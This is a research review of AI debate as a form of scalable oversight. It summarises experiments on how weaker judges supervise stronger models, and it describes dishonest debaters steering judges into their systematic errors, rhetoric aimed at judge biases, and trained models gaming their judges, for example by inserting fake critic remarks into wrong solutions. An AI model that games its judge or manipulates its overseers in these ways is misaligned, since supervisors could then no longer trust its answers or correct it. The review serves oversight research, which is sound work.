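A direct test would have a weak and a strong model debate the same questions twice, swapping sides the second time, and report the two results separately. Averaging them, as an overall rating does, hides the case that should worry supervisors, in which the stronger model argues for the wrong answer.

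### When the judge can see everything

A supervisor of very capable AI may have all the relevant information and still not understand it. To get closer to this situation, Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Three hid a text from the judge, as before, and the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, hid nothing. The researchers varied the gap in ability between debaters and judge by keeping Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater in the main experiments and changing the judge, which was Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 or the much smaller Gemma 7B.

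When answers were assigned, debate did better than consultancy. Its advantage over a judge answering alone was less consistent. When a text was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, it helped GPT-3.5 a little, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's improvement was small enough to be chance. Gemma 7B did worse with a debate than without one, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to follow the debates and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn from debaters no better than itself.

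The experiments also included cases where a debater defends the answer it would have chosen anyway. Judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice when the debater faced an opponent than when a consultant argued alone, but they also accepted right choices somewhat less often.

To rate debaters' skill, Kenton and colleagues sampled 512 debates between five debaters. The weakest was Gemma 7B, and the strongest was Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing the best of four drafts. Every debater was more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer. When the judge couldn't see the text the debaters were discussing, this advantage seemed to grow slightly with skill, and better debaters led to more accurate judgements. When nothing was hidden from the judge, neither trend was clear, and the debaters' ratings were closer together. The researchers suggest that a judge who can examine the question directly depends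 less on what the debaters say.

These results support the claim that truth is an advantage for both weak and strong debaters. They don't show that the advantage grows with ability on the kind of problem debate is meant for. They also provide little evidence about whether stronger debaters can expose weaker ones, because the rated debates consisted only of opening arguments that both sides wrote at the same time. The judge chose the better of two separate arguments, and neither debater could point out flaws in the other's.

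In the full three-round debates, the debaters did respond to each other, and wrong verdicts were often the judge's fault. Kenton and colleagues studied 12 logic puzzles on which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often after the truthful debater had correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. In Khan and colleagues' reading task, by contrast, the truthful debater had usually failed to make a good case when the judge chose wrongly.

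### Better debaters or better judges?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the gap between debaters and judge more systematically. They used 13 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to a 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, as both debaters and judges. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better. They also gave each model separate Elo ratings for judging and debating. A judge scored by choosing the correct answer, and the debating model scored when the judge chose the wrong one.

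The judging ratings rose with general ability on three of the four datasets, while the debating ratings stayed flat. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, both were mostly flat. Accuracy therefore depended on the judge's skill and hardly at all on how much stronger the debaters were than the judge. Engels and colleagues found this promising because even very persuasive debaters might not overwhelm a skilled judge.

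However, the line may be flat because the advocates for the true and false answers improved together. Each result combines one debating model with one judging model, which implies that the same model argued both sides. Engels and colleagues describe the flat rating as an expected result of the adversarial format. Their experiment can't show what would happen if only the advocate for the false answer improved. It was also small, with 20 questions from each dataset.

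The researchers used the fitted lines to estimate how well supervision would work in a chain, where a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. They estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time if the final system's general rating was 400 points above the first supervisor's, and less often for larger gaps. This was the best result among the four kinds of oversight they modelled, but debate had an advantage because a judge who guesses at random gets half of all debates right, whereas guessing almost never worked in the other three. The estimate is also an extrapolation, since the ratings of the models they tested spanned only 274 points.

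### Five pairings on code and logic

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues ran debates between much more capable models, again with nothing hidden from the judge. The same model played proposer and critic, so the difference in ability was between the debaters and a weaker judge. The critic accepted or disputed the proposer's solution, both made two rounds of speeches, and the judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared debate with open consultancy.

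The coding tasks were 976 problems from programming contests, where a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, where the answer must match a hidden grid exactly.

Elasky and colleagues measured judges by macro-F1 because many judges tend to accept whatever they read, which would have made accuracy misleading. If 60 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts them all is 60% accurate but doesn't help the supervisor tell which ones are correct. For the label "correct", F1 combines the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are correct. F1 for "incorrect" is calculated the same way from the solutions the judge rejects, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The judge who accepts everything scores 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect",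 so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

In the table, gains are in hundredths of macro-F1, which the researchers call percentage points.

| Task | Debaters (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
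| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

Debate clearly helped three pairings. The differences for gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the experiment could easily have missed real gains of up to about 3 to 5 points. With a simpler judge prompt, the larger Qwen pair's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, and Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure more reliable. Using that figure, the gains for the three pairings range from about 7 to 16 points.

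In the successful pairings, debate mainly made judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with consultancy, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. When critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong solutions rather than inventing flaws in correct ones.

This is encouraging, but the critic had no assigned side. A commenter on the researchers' summary of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), objected that the format was more like a grader with extra help than adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. A critic that must attack every solution could well produce more spurious critiques.

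### When does a critic help?

The gap between how many problems the debaters and the judge can solve doesn't explain which pairings benefited. On the coding tasks, this gap was wider for the smaller Qwen pair, which gained nothing, than for the larger pair, which gained the most. Elasky and colleagues also found that in all five pairings, models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that doesn't explain the difference either.

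In the three successful pairings, unlike the others, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers measured this by comparing the critic's initial verdicts with those of a judge that saw only the solution. In the smaller Qwen pair, the critic was ahead by only 0.7 points, and gpt-oss-120B was slightly worse than its judge.

Elasky and colleagues propose a further condition, that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and recorded whether it had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, judges did so at least 88% of the time in both full debate and consultancy. The rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. Having a critic seems to have made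 these weaker judges check less.

The evidence for this condition is weaker than the evidence that the critic must be the better classifier. In both unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge and the judge also checked less, so either problem could have caused the failure. Even a judge that did check relied heavily on the critic. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, a measure of how often it labelled solutions correctly, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. The researchers' summary describes much of this as probably "rubber stamping". Part of the drop must come from question difficulty, since critics tend to get the harder questions wrong. The judge also did more than copy the critic, which would have given it a score of 0% whenever the critic was wrong, but it clearly had difficulty overruling a mistaken critic.

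That would be a serious weakness in a contest between unequal debaters. A judge who mostly follows the better classifier does well when that model is trying to be right. If the model were trying to win instead, the judge would need to notice when it was wrong, which even the successful judge struggled to do.

The researchers warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and they describe their conditions as a hypothesis that fits these results. They also can't fully separate these conditions from general capability, because the strongest models did only the logic puzzles, which were much harder than the coding problems.

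### Rebuttals added nothing

Elasky and colleagues repeated the debates with only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement. In the pairings where debate helped, judges did equally well without the later speeches and reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases, so the whole gain came from the critic's one independent review. More computing power alone doesn't explain the gain, because when two Qwen judges got a second consultant on the coding tasks, one showed no clear improvement and the other did worse.

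Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues had likewise found no benefit from extra rounds. This fits badly with the theory, in which a long exchange lets debaters narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it. But the models in these experiments weren't trained to use later turns. Elasky and colleagues' debaters also couldn't change their positions, and each wrote its speech without seeing the other's speech for that round. Rebuttals might still help if debaters are trained to use them, or if the first critique is misleading and the proposer needs to answer it.

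### A stronger judge leaves less to gain

For the larger Qwen pair, Elasky and colleagues also gave the same transcripts to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, which is the same model as the debaters. In consultancy, its macro-F1 was 0.805, compared with 0.692 for the weaker judge. In debate, the two judges scored almost the same, with 0.837 for the stronger and 0.833 for the weaker. The gain from debate therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, and with the simpler prompt it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

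A critic brought the weaker judge up to roughly the level of the stronger one. Debate's gain over consultancy is a poor measure of how well debate works, because by that measure debate looked far less useful with the stronger judge, even though the judgements were no worse.

### Adding mathematics

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three pairings on olympiad-style mathematics problems. The macro-F1 scores below include an extra baseline in which the judge saw only the solution.

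| Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The researchers count the first two as successes because debate beat consultancy. But all three judges did worse with consultancy than with the solution alone, because hearing the proposer defend its work led them to accept more wrong answers. Compared with the solution alone, debate helped the larger Qwen pair, made no real difference to gpt-oss and hurt the smaller Qwen pair. The earlier successes in code and logic are much stronger by this comparison. For Gemini, debate scored 0.906 and the solution alone 0.719.

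The commenter who questioned the format also worried that macro-F1 favours judges who divide their verdicts more evenly, and that a critic would encourage judges to do this. The researchers replied by reporting plain accuracy. Debate still beat consultancy in the same five cases, by about 11 percentage points for each pairing on logic and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code. In mathematics, the gains were only 2.5 points for the larger Qwen pair and 5.0 for gpt-oss.

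All of these scores depend on the answer key, and debate can look bad when the key is wrong. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that judges accepted 90% of the solutions marked wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw the solution alone. The researchers blamed faulty tests and unclear instructions. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters produced ten entries and the judge agreed, but the test required nine. A review of all 1,140 tasks flagged problems in 57%.

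In their original paper, the researchers gave a related difficulty as a reason to leave out mathematics. A correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning, and a critic may approve the answer without testing the step it depends on. They also found the opposite case in a pilot debate about handing out sweets to 25 students. Qwen3.5-122B misread the problem and answered 300. The critic, another copy of the same model, checked the arithmetic, called the derivation sound and approved the wrong answer.

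## Does the judge recognise a flaw once it has been pointed out?

In the debate about the sweets, nobody told the judge about the flaw. But a judge can hear what is wrong with an argument and still accept it, as Gemini 1.5 Pro often did in the logic puzzles that Kenton and colleagues examined. Some weaker judges summarise a critic's points instead of checking them. A judge may also hold a firm opinion before the debate starts, trust one answer because its source is usually right, or respond to how an argument is presented.

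### Judges who already have an opinion

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can move people away from false beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, on ten scientific and technical topics such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. In all, 507 people took part across five versions of the experiment.

Carro and colleagues first recorded what each person believed about the topic in general. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft will probably also believe that the United States merely funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, when it actually banned such flights. The researchers balanced each group so that about half held the true general belief and half the false one. They could then detect whether a debate corrected people's mistakes or talked them out of the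 truth.

With this design, people should start out right about half the time, and four of the five groups did, at between 50% and 52%. The main debate group started at 41.3%, which the balancing doesn't explain and which may be due to chance. After reading a debate, that group was right 57.6% of the time, a statistically significant rise. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

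The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit of debate because the group started so low. If some people guessed wrong the first time and then guessed again, the group's accuracy would have moved back towards 50% even if they had learned nothing. At the end, the debate group was about 9 points ahead of the consultancy group. Two other groups that read a debate before discussing it had normal starting points. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, though neither rise was statistically significant. All three groups improved, so debate probably helps people with these questions, but it is uncertain by how much.

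Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. Those in the main debate group and one of the discussion groups were right about 61% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 28% of judgements were that confident, so a supervisor who kept only those would leave most questions undecided.

### Sceptics and COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had stronger views. They screened 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, before and after a session with GPT-4o. The researchers ran 448 consultancy sessions and 448 debates, in which two copies of the model argued and the judge could question both.

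| Judges | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63% → 56% | 64% → 71% |
| Sceptical | 59% → 64% | 62% → 69% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 percentage points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant). Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, so this difference doesn't show that debate mainly helps people whose beliefs are already sound. The advantages differ because consultants misled the mainstream judges, while the sceptics improved somewhat even with a consultant.

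The sceptics also began almost as accurate as everyone else. Their general distrust of official views on COVID-19 didn't make them wrong about most of the particular claims, so the experiment is weaker evidence about correcting stubborn errors than the labels suggest. How often people changed a wrong answer is better evidence. After a debate in which one debater argued for the truth, 62% of those who had been wrong but not very sure (a confidence of up to 40%) switched to the right answer, compared with 33% of those who had been wrong and at least 70% confident.

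### One persuader or two

In the consultancy sessions, a model arguing alone was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but it also talked many judges out of correct answers. Among judges whose first answer was wrong, 75% switched when the consultant argued for the truth, while 51% of those whose first answer was right switched when it argued for the falsehood.

Judges were much less likely to abandon a right answer when an opponent replied to the case against it. Among mainstream judges who began with the right answer, 61% abandoned it after a lone consultant argued against it. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that only 13% did so in debates, where the same model argued for the falsehood but another copy of it argued back.

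A model's success in persuading people one to one is therefore a poor guide to what it can do in a debate, though it does show what could happen if the opponent has nothing useful to say. Both debaters here were GPT-4o and had reference sources to cite. If one debater were much weaker, the judge would be in a situation closer to consultancy, and the figure to worry about would be 61% rather than 13%.

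### When the AI is usually right

Consultants in these experiments are wrong about half the time, so a judge who always agrees with them does badly. Real AI systems are right more often than that, so people have a good reason to defer to them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this more realistic situation with participants who knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

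The first study recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions, which GPT-4 got right 75% of the time. Everyone could discuss the question with GPT-4. Half first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers, which is like a debate without rebuttals. The arguments didn't improve accuracy overall, but they did help when GPT-4's own answer was wrong.

Helping judges reject wrong answers may not raise their overall accuracy if it also makes them reject more right ones. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and hearing both sides makes judges 12 points better at rejecting wrong answers but 4 points worse at accepting right ones. The gain is 0.25 × 12 = 3 points and the loss is 0.75 × 4 = 3 points, so accuracy doesn't change. If the model is right 90% of the time, judges would have to get 36 points better at rejecting wrong answers to offset the same 4-point loss. Spurious critiques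 therefore reduce accuracy more as the model under supervision improves, unless judges also get better at dismissing them.

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave participants long answers written by GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. Half of the participants also got research guidance from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, even when the answers were wrong. So a judge who has checked a claim badly may be harder to correct than one who hasn't checked it.

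Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. People seem to have contributed partly by knowing things that the model didn't. On factual questions, those who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. This works while people know things that models don't, but it doesn't involve seeing through a bad argument.

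### Arguments aimed at a judge's biases

Judges with no prior opinion can still respond to how an argument is presented. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured this with detective stories. One model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had read the story and were told not to invent facts. As judges, 369 people recruited online each read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for being right.

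The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to appeal to a known bias and left the other side's unchanged. They used four kinds of rhetoric, aimed at the tendencies to be swayed by early information, favour longer arguments, overlook fallacies and trust technical language. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

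The rhetoric shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If both sides would otherwise win half their debates, the side using it would win about 59%. The four kinds of rhetoric had estimated effects between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The results don't show whether any kind worked better than the others.

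Liu and colleagues also selected which debates to show people. They tested each rewritten debate on six model judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away, so the average effect of such rhetoric is probably smaller than 8.6 points. But a debater that wanted to win could select speeches in the same way, by drafting several and using the one that works best on a model judge.

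The figures on speaking order are more worrying. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, which means the first speaker still won 59% of the time when it was wrong. Being right raised a speaker's win rate by only about 4 points, less than rhetoric did, and judges overall were right only slightly more than half the time.

Liu and colleagues take the gap between 63% and 41% as evidence that speaking first helps. It may, but they used only four stories, and in each story the same side always went first, so some of the gap could come from the stories. The innocent suspects were also the ones earlier readers had found most suspicious, which made these hard cases. Still, even with rebuttals and knowledge of the whole story, the truthful debaters rarely made the difference clear to someone who hadn't read it.

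Among the 242 judges who explained their choice, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the rest. Physical evidence may be a better guide than motive or opportunity, or careful readers may just tend to mention it. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether directing judges towards such evidence would help.

### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

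A bias that shifts verdicts by a few points makes debate less accurate. A systematic mistake about a particular question can be worse, because a debater may be able to choose which question the judge has to answer. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, which shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. ("Judge hacking" means winning through such errors instead of by being right.)

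The debate about the primes up to 100 shows how this could happen. Alice's total is one too high, so she must eventually call a non-prime number prime, but she can choose which of the 75 non-primes it is. Suppose the judge classifies 99 of the 100 numbers correctly but is convinced that 91 is prime. If Alice knows this, she puts the extra prime in whichever half contains 91. Bob identifies the false half every time but still loses, because the judge accepts that 91 is prime.

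A test on random cases would put this judge's accuracy at 99%, yet a dishonest Alice can win every debate about the total. If Alice instead gives the correct count, Bob can keep disputing whichever half contains 91 until the judge wrongly rules against her. Extra ability helps a dishonest debater here if it helps them predict where the judge will go wrong. A truthful debater gains nothing from finding the flaw faster, because the judge won't recognise it when it is pointed out.

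Irving's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. He sketches a protocol meant to tolerate these errors, in which the debater attacking a claim can also tamper with part of the human input. In a comment, Wei Dai asked how anyone could find out what the share is. Many of the questions people would have to answer have no independent source of truth to check their answers against.

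### What a jury adds

If judges make different mistakes, a majority vote can correct some of them. Three judges who are each right 60% of the time, and whose errors are independent, reach a correct majority 65% of the time. Seven such judges do so 71% of the time. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time no matter how many judges there are. Voting makes matters worse on a question that misleads most people. Three independent judges who each have a 40% chance of being right have only a 35% chance of reaching a correct majority.

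Carro and colleagues report their best human result with weighted voting, which gives more confident judges more weight. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With ordinary voting, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Both rises were statistically significant.

The researchers formed these juries afterwards by combining the answers of people who had already judged debates, so the jurors never met. The rises of nearly 20 points are also partly due to the low starting figures, since the pool included the group that began at 41.3%. A fairer comparison is with the same people judging alone, who were right about 61% of the time after the debate. Ordinary voting added about 1 point to that figure, and weighted voting added about 4.

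Discussing the question after the debate did little to improve judges' accuracy. When groups of two to four judges talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another version, one person discussed the question with two models, each arguing for one of the statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

### Model judges, alone and in panels

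Carro and colleagues also had models judge the debates. Without instructions about what to believe, most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

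Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Gemma chose the right answer nearly three quarters of the time before the debate but did no better than chance after it, so a lack of information doesn't explain the drop. Carro and colleagues suggest that weak open models struggle to evaluate a strong debater's arguments, while Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debaters to gain much from them.

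To imitate judges with opinions, Carro and colleagues also gave models a true or false general belief in their standing instructions. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The instructions told the models to judge from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that a model that kept its view may have been following the first instruction rather than resisting the evidence.

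For the model juries, the researchers built panels of three or seven judges. Judges with the false belief had a majority of one in half the panels and a minority of one in the other half. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, neither kind of voting significantly improved accuracy. This is expected when judges mostly keep the beliefs they were given, because the initial majority then decides the verdict, and that majority was wrong in half the panels. Larger panels were no better than smaller ones.

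When the copies discussed the case, they tended to conform. In panels of three, 25% of the judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of minority judges changed their answer, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. This drop came mainly from panels that had started with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

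Minority judges who started with the correct answer also changed their minds more often than those who started with the false one. In panels of three, 25.8% of the initially correct judges switched, compared with 17.7% of the initially wrong ones. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The initially correct judges were, if anything, more confident beforehand. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

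This result doesn't support so strong a conclusion. When the researchers took confidence into account, the difference for panels of three was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.22). They also offer another explanation, that models hold on to an assigned false belief more firmly than to an assigned true one. The panel members were also discussing a debate they had read, not competing for a reward. The result is therefore a better argument against requiring copies of one model to agree than against debate.

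In panels that mixed five different models, by contrast, minority judges with the false belief changed their minds more often than those with the correct one (27.8% versus 11.1% in panels of seven). Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges had also received different demographic profiles, so the improvement may not have come from mixing the models. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in mixed panels.

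Even judges from different developers may make many of the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tests how well small models judge whether answers are correct, including every three-member jury that can be formed from five of them. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. When models discussed their verdicts, no group did better than its strongest member had done alone.

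### Accusing the opponent of manipulation

A debater can respond to misleading rhetoric by pointing it out to the judge. But readers of the 2018 debate proposal objected in online discussions that a losing debater can accuse its opponent of manipulating the judge, whether or not this is true. If the accusation is serious enough, the judge might stop reading what the opponent writes.

One commenter proposed penalising accusations. If Alice tells the judge to stop reading Bob, the judge stops and decides the debate by a lottery that Alice has only a 25% chance of winning. A debater that expects to win more often than that has no reason to make a false accusation. But if Bob really is manipulating the judge, he wins 75% of the time after being caught, so manipulation becomes a good strategy for almost any debater.

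Other odds don't solve the problem. In the table, a debater's "honest chance" is its chance of winning if neither side manipulates the judge or makes an accusation. The table assumes that the victim of real manipulation always accuses.

| Accuser's chance in the lottery | A false accusation pays if your honest chance is | Manipulation pays if your honest chance is |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | below 25% | below 75% |
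| 50% | below 50% | below 50% |
| 75% | below 75% | below 25% |

If the judge gives an accuser a fixed chance of winning, every debater that expects to lose gains from manipulation when that chance is 50% or less, and from false accusations when it is 50% or more. A fixed chance can't deter both tactics because it treats true and false accusations alike, so the judge has to decide whether the accusation is true.

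Suppose the accuser wins if the judge upholds the accusation and loses otherwise. To deter a debater with a 20% chance of winning honestly from both manipulation and false accusation, the judge would have to uphold more than 80% of true accusations and fewer than 20% of false ones. The only relevant measurement comes from Liu and colleagues, who asked judges after the verdict whether they had noticed any bias. Only 30% of those who had read a manipulated debate correctly identified the side responsible. If judges upheld true accusations at that rate, manipulation would improve the odds of any debater with less than a 70% chance of winning honestly.

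An explicit accusation might raise that figure, since the judge would know where to look. The judges who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. If noticing the rhetoric caused this difference, pointing it out could more than cancel the 8.6-point shift. But the difference may instead exist because judges who already found a side unconvincing were more willing to call it biased. Liu and colleagues also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so no debater could object to the rhetoric. Their debates also had no false accusations, which might be just as effective at making judges distrust an honest debater.

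Debate needs an assumption here because nobody has an independent way to tell real refutations from fake ones. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a forum post, assumes that every bad argument, including every bad refutation, has an explanation of why it is bad. A debater who is falsely accused could then explain what is wrong with the accusation, but the judge would still have to recognise the better answer. The assumption also doesn't cover manipulation that stops the judge from taking in the answer at all. One commenter compared this to a software bug that lets an attacker take over a computer through the messages it reads, so that a warning in the next message comes too late.

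A judge could respond more cautiously by disregarding the disputed passage and deciding the debate on the remaining evidence. Catching one side in a trick doesn't prove that the other side's answer is right, and this approach gives a false accuser less to gain. But it also makes manipulation less risky, since at worst the judge ignores the trick.

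## What do debaters learn when they are trained to win?

A trick that shifts verdicts by a few points does limited harm in a single debate but can do much more in training, because rewarding debaters for winning makes whatever won more common, whether or not it was true.

This can happen quickly. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a phrase that raises the judge's acceptance rate from 60% to 90%. If each round of training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to how often the judge accepts it, the phrase appears in 37% of answers after ten rounds and 97% after twenty. The model doesn't have to understand the judge or intend to deceive it. Arguments that expose real flaws spread in the same way, so what debaters learn depends on which kind of argument wins more often.

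Tricks may also carry over to new questions more easily than real skill does. In a 2026 study of debate training at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues compared the rewards that models earned on training problems and on new ones. The gap was much smaller when the rewards came from a model judge than when they were based on the true answers. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on all sorts of questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

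### The first gain from training

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to find a clear gain in judge accuracy from training debaters, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3 8B to argue for assigned answers about stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, couldn't read. When two copies of the trained model debated, the judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate than before the training. Training consultants also made them more persuasive, but it didn't make the judge more accurate.

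The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories. A second judge, GPT-4o, ranked the debaters at different stages of training almost exactly as the first judge did (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation was only 0.51 for consultants, so they had probably learned to please one particular judge.

Debaters showed little sign of learning to refute each other. Judges were right 77% of the time in debates, and 75% of the time when they read speeches from two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. Judges were as accurate in debates with one round, in which nobody could reply, as in debates with two.

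### Training without an opponent

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies training without an opponent, which helps show what an opponent adds. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without an answer key. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted. Zhou calls this self-play, but no copy of the model argued against the answers.

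Zhou also told the model to answer without working through the problem first, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors to exploit. During training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

Other judges also accepted wrong answers more often when they were produced after training. A larger Qwen3 model accepted 57% of the wrong answers produced before training and 77% of those produced after. Zhou also tried a panel of judges from three developers that accepted an answer only if all three agreed. Its acceptance rate for wrong answers still rose, from 44% before training to 55% after.

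The judge could have done better, since the same small model solved 93% of the problems when given room to reason. When Zhou made it write down its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou just told it to recompute the solution. But this remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it made an even smaller judge slightly worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. The remedy is therefore least useful for the questions debate is meant for, which are those the judge can't answer.

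The acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, which is 80 points when 20% are right and 16 points when 84% are right. Zhou measured an excess of about 9 points in a run like the second case. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, only three of five runs showed exploitation.

Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model without a critic. The model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, worked on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

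The model learned to add comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a pile, one at a time and in order, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the letters not yet typed. The model answered 128, because each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not. It assumed that the secretary would type letter 9 first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed it already, or the boss may deliver it when part of the pile is gone. Including these cases gives 704. The model's solution included the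 remark "Bob can't find flaws", although no critic called Bob took part. The judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted it.

### What a critic added

In the debate version, Kenton and colleagues trained the same model to play both proposer and critic, with opposed rewards and a fixed judge. Both players could reason privately, but the judge saw only the proposer's solution and a short critique. The researchers used the true answers to measure accuracy but not to train the debaters.

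| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Before rounding, the critic added 2.11 points and true answers added 4.67, so the critic recovered 45% of what the model lost by learning from a judge instead of from true answers. The judge helped train a model clearly better than itself, since it could solve only 66.7% of the problems.

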